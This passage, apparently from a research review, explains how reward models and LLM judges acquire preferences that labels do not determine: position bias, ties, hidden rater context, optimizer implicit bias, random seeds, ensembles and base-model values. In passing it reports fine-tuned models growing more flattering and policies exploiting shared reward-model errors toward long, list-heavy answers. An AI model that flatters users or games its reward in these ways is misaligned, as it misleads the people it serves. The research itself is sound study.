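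Zarei and colleagues suggest that models fall back on position when they cannot find a difference in quality. This is plausible, but the evidence is less direct than it looks. The pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were barely more similar in wording or structure than the others. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 15 model judges and found that position bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers. However, they measured that gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, counting inconsistent verdicts as ties. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore produce a gap of zero, however different the answers were. An independent measure of quality would make the test stronger.

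The direction and size of the habit also vary between models. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, favoured the first answer on average. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts depended on the order for 908 pairs of summaries. It favoured the second summary in 794 of those pairs and the first in one. Among 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins was between 0.2 and 19.2 percentage points away from 50%, and the gap tended to be smaller for frontier and reasoning models. Order made little difference to overall results in *AgentLens* (2026), where models reviewed the work of coding agents side by side.

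A reward model that scores each answer separately cannot learn a preference for the first or second position from randomly ordered pairs, but an evaluator that reads both answers together can develop one. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes an evaluator trained on human comparisons that favoured whichever answer came first. On average, the part of its score that depended on order was 1.5 times as large as the part that depended on content. An earlier version of the paper reported accuracy of up to 95.2% because its test always put the human-preferred answer first.

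### Letting raters call a tie

An obvious remedy is a third button. Liu, Ge and Zhu propose training reward models with a version of the Bradley–Terry model from 1967 that allows ties. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, then

P(y₁ wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + θ · e^r₂)

The formula for P(y₂ wins) is the same with the two scores swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The parameter θ, which is at least 1, sets how readily raters call ties. At θ = 1 there are no ties, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. At θ = 2, two answers with equal scores each have a one-third chance of winning, and the chance of a tie is also one-third. Raters who have no view can record a tie instead of inventing a winner, and training on that tie pulls the two scores together.

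Under this model, forcing raters to choose also makes real preferences look weaker than they are. With θ = 2 and a true score gap of 1, raters choose the better answer 57.6% of the time, choose the worse one 15.5% of the time, and call a tie in the remaining 26.9%. If the form has no tie button and raters toss a coin instead, the better answer gets 57.6% plus half of 26.9%, or 71.0%. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model converts this to a score gap of 0.90. Liu, Ge and Zhu derive a formula for this shrinkage, which is at most 0.22 when θ = 2, and use it to correct reward models trained on existing data without ties.

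Their correction assumes that raters break ties evenly, but the findings on typicality and position give reason to doubt this. Suppose that two answers are equally good, θ is still 2, and raters who would have called a tie pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The longer answer then gets one third of the labels from clear verdicts and 60% of another third from ties. Its total share is 53.3%, which gives a fitted gap of 0.13. The correction treats this gap as a real preference weakened by forced choice and raises it to 0.15, which slightly increases the effect of the raters' habit.

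Recording ties when the labels are collected avoids this problem if raters use the option. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their comparisons of overall quality, DeepSeek-V3.1 used it on only one of 1,200 pairs with the article first, and on none with the article last. With the article first, the share of verdicts that depended on the order of the pair rose from 53% to 70%. The option worked better when judges considered one criterion at a time, such as coherence, and wrote an analysis before choosing. Together, the option and the written analysis cut order-dependent verdicts by 44–65%. The judges then called 51–67% of comparisons equal in both orders, which suggests that when forced to choose, they had been picking winners in many pairs where they could find no difference.

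There is less evidence about ties that human raters label. Liu, Ge and Zhu could not get a suitable dataset of these, so they tested their method on ties that language models had labelled.

### When raters disagree

Raters who each have a clear preference would not press a tie button, even if the group splits evenly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat such splits as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, their instructions, and the day of the week.

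With hidden context, ordinary reward learning provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the data. The proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

At the best fit, an answer's predicted number of wins must equal its actual number of wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins in total, so the scores rank answers by their total wins. An answer's result against a particular rival counts only as part of that total.

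When raters are split between two answers, other answers can therefore decide between them. Suppose half the raters rank four answers A, C, B, D from best to worst, and the other half rank them B, D, A, C. The raters are evenly split between A and B.

If the data contain only A, B and C, A has the higher average win rate. It wins 50% of its comparisons with B and 100% of those with C, an average of 75%, while B wins 50% of its comparisons with each of the other two. If the data contain only A, B and D, B has the higher average, because everyone prefers B to D and only half prefer A to D.

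| Answers in the data | A's average share of wins | B's average share of wins | Fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 75% | 50% | A is 0.76 higher |
| A, B, D | 50% | 75% | B is 0.76 higher |
| A, B, C, D | 67% | 67% | A and B are equal |

A gap of 0.76 implies that 68% of raters prefer the favoured answer, but exactly half do. The gap is also nearly twice the one the length habit produced, even though every rater here chose sincerely and carefully.

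Real data do not meet the conditions of the proof. Many preference datasets have only one pair of answers per prompt, so a third answer can have an influence only if the network generalizes from similar answers to other prompts. The Borda count then indicates the direction of the effect but does not predict the result exactly. Still, the example shows how the choice of models that write the answers for raters to compare could unintentionally settle a disagreement.

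Pooling is sometimes harmless. The reward model generally ranks answers by their average value to raters if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently for each one. But comparisons record only which answer someone prefers, not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information.

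Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from a paragraph about the grant and 20% gain 10. On average the paragraph is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against it, which gives a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favour of leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method that sees only comparisons can always recover the order of average values. They note that a method that could do so might also be dangerous, because it would give more weight to people with intense preferences.

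They also tested a real case of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful, but an ordinary reward model gets no information about which criterion a rater used. The researchers gave three reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, and the one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%. The one trained on both did so in 25.1%, a compromise between the two goals that nobody had chosen.

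They propose using a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, the type that Zhang, Wang and colleagues found better at identifying disagreement. When answers were ranked by average score, one version trained on the combined data put the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs. Ranking answers by the bottom end of their ranges reduced this to 13.4%, and accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. This lets a developer choose caution where raters' labels conflict, though it does not decide whose view should win.

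### Who the raters are

Income is the hidden context in the Pell Grant example, and the same reasoning applies to age, country or religion. A group that supplies most of the comparisons has most of the influence on the scores, and a reward model cannot adjust for this without information about who made each choice.

Kirk and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how much this matters. Their 530 participants, from 52 countries, had rated chatbot answers two years earlier for PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned a separate profile for each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which, and also tried the original Llama model and a version given a description of them in its prompt. They preferred the two fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personal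 model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

The result is compatible with large differences between groups in the answers they want, although one might expect such differences to give the personal model a clear win. The method may have missed them because PRISM has only about 46 ratings per person, people's tastes may have changed in two years, and a pooled model can guess something about users from what they ask. The sample is also more white, Western and English-speaking than the world's population.

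Training on the pooled ratings did give the model some preferences that many raters seem to share. Fine-tuning made answers more flattering, more likely to build a relationship with the user, and longer, even though the models that wrote the original PRISM answers had instructions to stay under 50 words. Kirk and colleagues warn that these traits, which people reward in short tests, may do harm over time.

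PRISM is unusual in recording who its raters are. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's comparison website, which had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026 without asking visitors to create an account. Schools and universities use it widely, so students may well be overrepresented. A reward model trained on those votes would learn the preferences of whoever visited, and nobody could check which groups had decided the close comparisons.

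## What training does where the labels are silent

Training produces preferences even for comparisons that nobody labelled, where raters' habits can't determine the result. We can see how by working through a small reward model by hand.

### A reward model with two weights

Suppose a reward model describes each answer by two numbers, its helpfulness and the warmth of its tone, and gives it the score

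r = w₁ · helpfulness + w₂ · tone

For each labelled pair, let d be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. The score gap is then w · d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the rater's choice the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−w·d). Gradient descent responds to the pair by adding

η · (1 − p) · d

to the weights, where η is the learning rate. The step is large if the model gave the rater's choice a low probability, and close to zero if it already predicted that choice with confidence. Either way, the step points in the direction of d.

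After any number of steps, the weights therefore equal their starting values plus some combination of the differences between labelled answers. If both answers in every pair have the same tone, the second entry of every d is zero, and w₂ never moves. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) use this argument to show that if many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, gradient descent arrives at the one closest to the starting point, whatever the step size. Their result covers losses such as squared error, which reach their minimum at an exact fit.

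Suppose w₁ starts at 0 and w₂ at 0.3, as a random initialization might set them. In every labelled pair, one answer is more helpful by 1, the tones match, and raters pick the more helpful answer 90% of the time. Training raises w₁ to ln 9 ≈ 2.20, which reproduces the 90% rate, and leaves w₂ at 0.3. The reward model then gives an answer that is warmer by 1 a 57% chance of beating an equally helpful one. With another random seed, w₂ might have started at −0.3, and the same labels would have left that chance at 43%.

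### When tone varies with helpfulness

Features in real data usually vary, often together. Suppose the more helpful answer is also warmer by 0.5 in every pair, so that d = (1, 0.5). Each step now adds half as much to the weight on tone as to the weight on helpfulness. Starting from zero, training ends at 1.76 for helpfulness and 0.88 for tone, which again predicts 90%. Many other weights fit just as well, including 2.20 for helpfulness and 0 for tone, or 0 and 4.39.

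Raters in this example never compared two equally helpful answers that differed in tone, but the reward model predicts that 71% of them would choose the warmer of two such answers when their warmth differs by 1. Unlike the leftover weight of 0.3, this preference has the same direction for every seed, as long as the starting weights are small. Gradient descent produced this skew even though indifference to tone would have fit the labels equally well.

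The strength of the preference depends on the units we use for tone. If we double every tone value, the pairs have d = (1, 1), and tone gets as much weight as helpfulness.

| Tone values multiplied by | Tone's share of the score gap in labelled pairs | Predicted preference for the warmer of two equally helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 6% | 56% |
| 1 | 20% | 71% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 97% |

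All four reward models make the same predictions for the labelled pairs. A real reward model computes its own features, rather than using units someone picked by hand, and training gives more weight to properties that change those features a lot when it fits the labels. The architecture and the way the base model represents text can therefore determine a preference that no label covers.

The result also depends on the optimizer. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. In the pairs with d = (1, 0.5), the gradient for tone is always half the gradient for helpfulness, so the division cancels the difference and both weights rise equally. Starting from zero, both end at 1.46, and the predicted preference for the warmer answer is 81% instead of 71%.

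Adam can also change combinations of weights that the labels don't constrain. Here, one such combination is the weight on tone minus half the weight on helpfulness. Gradient descent leaves it at its starting value of 0, while Adam moves it to 0.73. Gunasekar and colleagues show that with some other optimizers, even the step size or the momentum (how much of the last step carries over into the next) can change which exact fit training reaches.

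### A recorded tie and a missing label

Suppose the data also includes pairs that differ only in tone, with d = (0, 1), and raters split evenly on them. If w₂ starts at 0.3, the model predicts that the warmer answer wins 57% of the time, but it wins only 50%. The average step is proportional to 0.50 − 0.57 = −0.07, so training lowers w₂ until it reaches zero. If these pairs had no labels, w₂ would have stayed at 0.3.

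Recorded ties are even more useful when tone and helpfulness vary together. Only the weights 2.20 and 0 fit both the evenly split pairs and the pairs with d = (1, 0.5), so training ends there. Even a few evenly split pairs would eventually have this effect, but training would take longer. A tie button would therefore prevent false preferences on the pairs where raters press it, and those ties would also correct the weights that decide other pairs.

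But the training data has to show the reward model the split among annotators, not just the majority's choice, and many datasets have only one label per pair. When annotators are evenly split, that label is effectively random. A thousand random labels on similar pairs cancel out if the model can distinguish the responses only by tone. A large network, however, can tell the pairs apart by their wording and learn each label separately.

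When a model can fit every label, training keeps widening the gap between scores, because a larger gap always makes the labels more probable. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a linear model the weights grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. From any starting point, their direction approaches the one that keeps the closest data points as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. The error in direction shrinks very slowly, as 1/log t after t steps.

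The starting point affects how a reward model breaks ties no matter how long training runs, although it eventually stops mattering for a classifier, which uses only the direction of the weights. If raters always chose the more helpful of two answers with the same tone, the weight on helpfulness would be about 7 after a thousand steps of size 1 and about 14 after a million. The weight on tone would be small by comparison, but it would still be 0.3, so the scores of two equally helpful answers that differed by 1 in warmth would still be 0.3 apart.

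Memorized labels can make the final model worse. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts the pairs in HH-RLHF into robust, ambiguous and non-robust. A policy did worse when its reward model was trained on all the pairs than when the reward model was trained on only the robust ones.

Stopping training early reduces memorization, but it also leaves the model's preferences about rare features unsettled. If only one pair in a hundred differs in humour, the weight on humour at first moves about a hundredth as fast as the weight on a feature that differs in every pair. A developer who stops training at that stage will leave the humour weight near its starting value, almost as if nobody had labelled those pairs.

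Weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, removes leftovers such as the 0.3, but the effect can be tiny in fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a weight the labels don't affect loses only 0.1% of its value. Weight decay also doesn't separate features that vary together. With gradient descent and d = (1, 0.5), tone still gets half as much weight as helpfulness.

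### Where the linear picture fails

In a deep network, the features change during training. Training updates that improve the network's estimate of helpfulness also alter layers it uses to represent tone, so scores for warm answers can shift even if no labelled pair differs in tone. The network's initial preference about tone can fade or persist, depending on the details of training.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained small image classifiers whose random initial weights ranged from very small to very large. They first used a low learning rate with stochastic gradient descent, which bases each step on a small sample of the data. All the networks learned over 99.5% of the training images, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Extending training to 5,000 passes through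 the data barely changed this spread. With the Adam optimizer, the spread was only about four points, and a standard recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum and weight decay removed it.

A network can therefore fit its labels and still carry traces of its initial weights, but ordinary training methods erase at least some of them. The experiment varied only the overall size of those weights and averaged the results over seeds, so it cannot show whether their random pattern affects what a network does where it has no labels. Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model instead of random weights, so what persists in them may be the base model's tendencies.

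### Simplicity bias

In the linear example, gradient descent divided the weight between two features that both predicted the labels. Deep networks often rely almost entirely on whichever feature is simpler, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made images that each contained a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. One of their networks reached 95.4% accuracy with only the photographs. But when they trained four standard networks on the combined images, all four relied entirely on the digits. Shuffling the photographs made no difference to the networks' predictions, while shuffling the digits made them random.

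Shah and colleagues also used artificial data, and defined a feature as simpler if a model using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. In one test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and got about 95% right. The researchers also proved, for a small network and a stylized dataset, that the weights on the complex feature barely move from their initial values. Training can thus leave a feature that predicts the labels much like one the labels give no information about.

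A reward model could similarly rely on, say, length instead of accuracy if both predicted raters' choices and length was easier to compute. Results from image classifiers are only suggestive evidence for this. If it did happen, it would be a skew, since retrained copies would probably settle on the same simple feature. When Shah and colleagues averaged the predictions of several independently trained networks, the ensemble still relied only on the simplest features.

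The bias depends on the optimizer. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, studied data where a bent boundary separates the classes better than a straight one. They proved that gradient descent learns the straight boundary in a small network, while a simplified version of Adam learns a bent one. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmarks that contain misleading clues.

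Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared SGD with Muon, a newer optimizer used for the language model DeepSeek-V4. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with an added bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, then tested them on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. Although both networks had learned from identical data, the one trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The researchers argue that SGD learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at once, and they support this with a mathematical analysis of simpler networks. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD. Neither optimizer is therefore generally safer against misleading clues, and changing the optimizer to train faster may also change how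 a model generalizes.

More data can overcome simplicity bias in some cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the data it fails to predict. A complex feature makes the rule longer, so using it shortens the total description only if it predicts enough extra labels, which is more likely with more data. Networks in their tests switched from simple to complex features as this theory predicts. However, if two features predict the labels equally well, using the complex one never shortens the description, so on this account more comparisons of the same kind would not make a reward model use it. Developers would need pairs in which the two features favour different answers.

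The bias may be especially strong in transformers, the type of network that most language models use. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a recent finding that the bias is so extreme that researchers can construct noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn from.

### Retraining with a new seed

If the labels don't settle a choice, retraining with a different random seed may change the outcome. A 2022 experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues provides a simple case for testing this. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then placed them in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The training reward never separated colour from shape, so it didn't determine which object the agents should prefer. The agents reliably went to the gem, as though they had learned to look for yellow things.

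In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) built a simpler version of the maze, trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. Most went to the yellow gem instead of the red line, and several showed no preference. When the line was green, many went to the line and others still went to the gem.

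The difference comes from how the agents receive images. A computer makes yellow by combining red and green light, and each agent receives the red, green and blue channels of an image separately. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red or only the green channel. If it uses the red channel, a green line is barely visible, so it goes to the yellow gem. If it uses the green channel, both objects are visible, and it presumably goes to the line because the line has the right shape. An apparent preference for colour or shape may then depend on which channel the agent happened to use.

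To check this, the researchers made the backgrounds black and tested a red line against a green one. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. An agent's preference between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it chose the yellow gem over the red line. This is strong support, but other causes could explain the rest of the variation, and some agents may really have learned the shape.

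Individual agents' preferences varied with the random seed, but the background also seems to have shifted the average preference, even though it was irrelevant to the choice. In the original test with a red line, agents with many different seeds leaned towards the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the background textures, whose colours were not evenly spread over the three channels. With black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

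Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing only a few agents would probably have missed this outcome. The researchers caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully.

Researchers had studied families of equally accurate models before 2020, under names such as "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity". D'Amour and colleagues showed that the problem arises in practical vision, language and medical systems. For instance, the accuracy of their 50 image classifiers had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, compared with about 0.1 on ordinary ones.

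They also distinguished underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward a misleading clue. If a skin-cancer classifier relies on surgeons' ink marks, for example, one would expect every retrained copy to share the fault, whereas copies of an underspecified system differ from one another. This distinction does not quite match the one between skew and noise, because silent labels can also bias every copy in the same way, as they did when tone varied with helpfulness.

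Their language experiment is closer to reward modelling. They pretrained BERT, an early language model, with five seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' scores matched human judgments about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. For a range of professions, the researchers then compared the scores for pairs such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and with "a woman is walking". The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Part of this variation depended on the pretraining seed, so some of it was in place before fine-tuning.

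Fine-tuning seeds still matter for more recent models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five seeds on standard language tests. On the most variable test, accuracy had a standard deviation of more than four points across seeds, and no seed was best on every test.

### Reward models that disagree, and ensembles

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the same kind of experiment with reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each version with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models of each size for each task.

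The reward models were nearly equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source as their training data. For the largest ones, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one point. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining seed agreed more. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was low, because the policy moved towards answers unlike the labelled ones.

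Averaging several reward models should help if each errs in its own way. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries. They then used a still larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy.

| What picks the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
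| Five reward models with different pretraining seeds | 90% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model not trained on them also judged the results from ensembles better than those from single reward models.

Ensembles of reward models did not remove biases that their members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning with a single reward model, about half of the policy's answers were lists for three of the five reward models, and the same was true with the ensemble of all five. Summaries from the policy trained with an ensemble doubled in length, though preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

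Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so raters favoured them about as often as they rejected them. In the linear example, an even split pulled the weight towards zero, but here it did not prevent a strong preference for lists. Perhaps lists in the data tended to come with other features that raters disliked, so a reward model could give lists a positive weight and still fit the split. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy starts producing answers very unlike the labelled ones, on which all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same direction.

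Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) later repeated part of this work with a newer base model, Google's Gemma 2B, in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to a single answer about who created Superman. This is limited evidence that the models' preferences differed, because only differences between scores matter, and the ten might have agreed on those. The ten-model test by Liu, Ge and Zhu provides stronger evidence because it measured the gap between the scores of two answers.

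Banerjee and colleagues propose strengthening the KL penalty for answers on which the reward models disagree. That would weaken preferences that come from the seed, but not those that all the models share.

Gemma 2B is no larger than the biggest reward models Eisenstein and colleagues used, so this replication provides little evidence about the effect of scale. In the original experiment, models with different pretraining seeds still disagreed at 3 billion parameters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider it infeasible to retrain frontier models many times, so it is hard to know how much of those models' behaviour depends on the seed.

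An ensemble's agreement is also an unreliable sign that a score is right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement among language reward models was only weakly related to their errors. Asking for labels on the pairs where the models disagreed most was no better than choosing pairs at random. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because they had fine-tuned every model from the same language model.

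## Values a reward model keeps from its base model

To find leanings that reward models inherit from a shared base model, researchers have to change the base model and keep the comparisons the same. Christian and colleagues did this for a few values. Their results are probably the most direct evidence that a base model can settle preferences that labels don't determine.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

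Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind this work, exhaustive token search, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That is about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. Because the search covers every one-token answer, it can't miss a high-scoring one.

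The researchers searched ten public reward models that ranked well on RewardBench. One of them, built on Gemma 2, scored "sonder" above "HOPE". The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own, and raters are unlikely to have taught the model to value it. Common words also tended to score higher. For the "worst thing ever", this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. Some of what looks like raters' typicality bias may therefore come from the base model, which learns word frequencies during pretraining.

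The 2025 evidence that the base model mattered was suggestive at best. On its own, the base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. Once the analysis included each model's leaderboard rank, the base model explained little additional variation. Base model and leaderboard rank are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models all used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

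### Love and freedom

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. One covers agency, meaning the pursuit of one's own goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family"). The other covers five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers scored the words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The negative prompts are a check, because a model that gives agency words high scores everywhere would also rank them highly as the worst thing.

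With the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher, as described earlier. With the negative prompts, both differences reversed, as they should if they reflect values. The effect sizes were 0.40–0.43, so the group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both groups were normally distributed, a random result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

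The Llama-based models lean towards agency only by comparison with the Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For the Gemma-based models, the figures were 5 and 0.

The results for the five moral concerns are less clear. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, which fits a difference in values. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher as both the best and the worst thing, and Gemma-based models did the same with loyalty and sanctity words. Those differences may come from how the models score certain words in general.

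### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

If these leanings came from the base models, they should be visible before any reward training. The researchers therefore looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns. For positive prompts, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed for negative prompts. These results held for both the pretrained models and the versions that Google and Meta had tuned to follow instructions.

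A second test treats the difference between two language models as a reward. When reinforcement learning includes a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximizes the objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^[r(x, y)/β] / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between those answers. The formula works for any two language models that give every answer some probability, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as π_ref and Llama as π, it gives the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

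Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and Llama 10% of the time. With β = 1 and c(x) = 0, the implicit reward for "Love" is ln(0.1/0.6) ≈ −1.8. But a meaningless string with a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁸ in Llama would get a reward of 9.2, although both models would almost never write it. To avoid this, Christian and colleagues multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Love" then scores about −0.63, and the meaningless string scores almost zero. As a check, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", and the weighted score recovered all ten.

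For the "greatest thing ever" prompt, the highest-scoring token in the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B was "Freedom". "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters with every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The pairings are not independent, because they reuse the same ten models and the same prompt, but they show that the difference is not specific to the two small models.

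### Training on identical comparisons

Public reward models differ in developer, data and size as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words at each one.

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four snapshots, and then stopped narrowing with more than half of the training left. The labels had moved each model towards the other. The Gemma-based model scored "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower than before, while the Llama-based model scored "families" higher and "decision" lower.

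The researchers also trained models on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The gap shrank with more comparisons, but it took about 100,000 to nearly close it. The source of the data made little difference.

Two results suggest that 100,000 is not a general threshold. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not shrink during training on Skywork, and remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its leanings too.

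The two models in each pair learned from the same labels, so the difference between them must come from the starting models. Pretraining is probably the main source, because the pretrained versions of those models show the same pattern. It may not be the only source, though the paper's title implies that it is. The reward models started from instruction-tuned versions, which Google and Meta had already trained on preferences of their own, so some of what the reward models inherited may come from earlier raters.

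The researchers also used a low learning rate and trained only a small set of added weights, and both choices could help a reward model keep its base model's values. They fixed the random seeds, so the results do not show how much the remaining gap would vary from run to run.

Using one-word answers is another limitation. Reward models normally score whole paragraphs, and two models that rank "freedom" and "love" in opposite orders may still rank two pieces of advice about a family quarrel the same way. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns. A stronger test would use pairs of full answers that are equally helpful but differ in whether they stress independence or relationships.

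### Which model is closer to people

The training runs show that at least one model in each pair has a preference that the labels didn't determine. They can't show which model is closer to what people value, or whether both are far from it.

The 2025 paper includes a rough outside check. On the website EloEverything, visitors see two items (things, people or ideas) and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected about 1.8 million of these choices and compared the resulting ranking with those of the ten reward models. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model ordered a random pair of items the way people did about 65% of the time, and the way another model did about 78%.

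The reward models may share leanings that people don't have, whichever base model they use. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for visitors and 6,591st for the models. The researchers suspect that training data meant to make models harmless caused this low rank, because words for minority groups appear disproportionately in its rejected answers. That skew would come from the labels, so changing the base model would not remove it.

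The comparison is imperfect because EloEverything's visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and ranking something higher is not quite the same as calling it the greatest thing ever. Noise in the human ranking would also lower its agreement with any model.

### Does the lean reach the final model?

Christian and colleagues measured reward scores but did not use them to train chat models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tracked language models through preference training. They used a psychology task in which someone has baked a cake and a friend privately rates it from one to five stars. The model chooses what the friend would say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, to being kind,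 and to how the speaker comes across.

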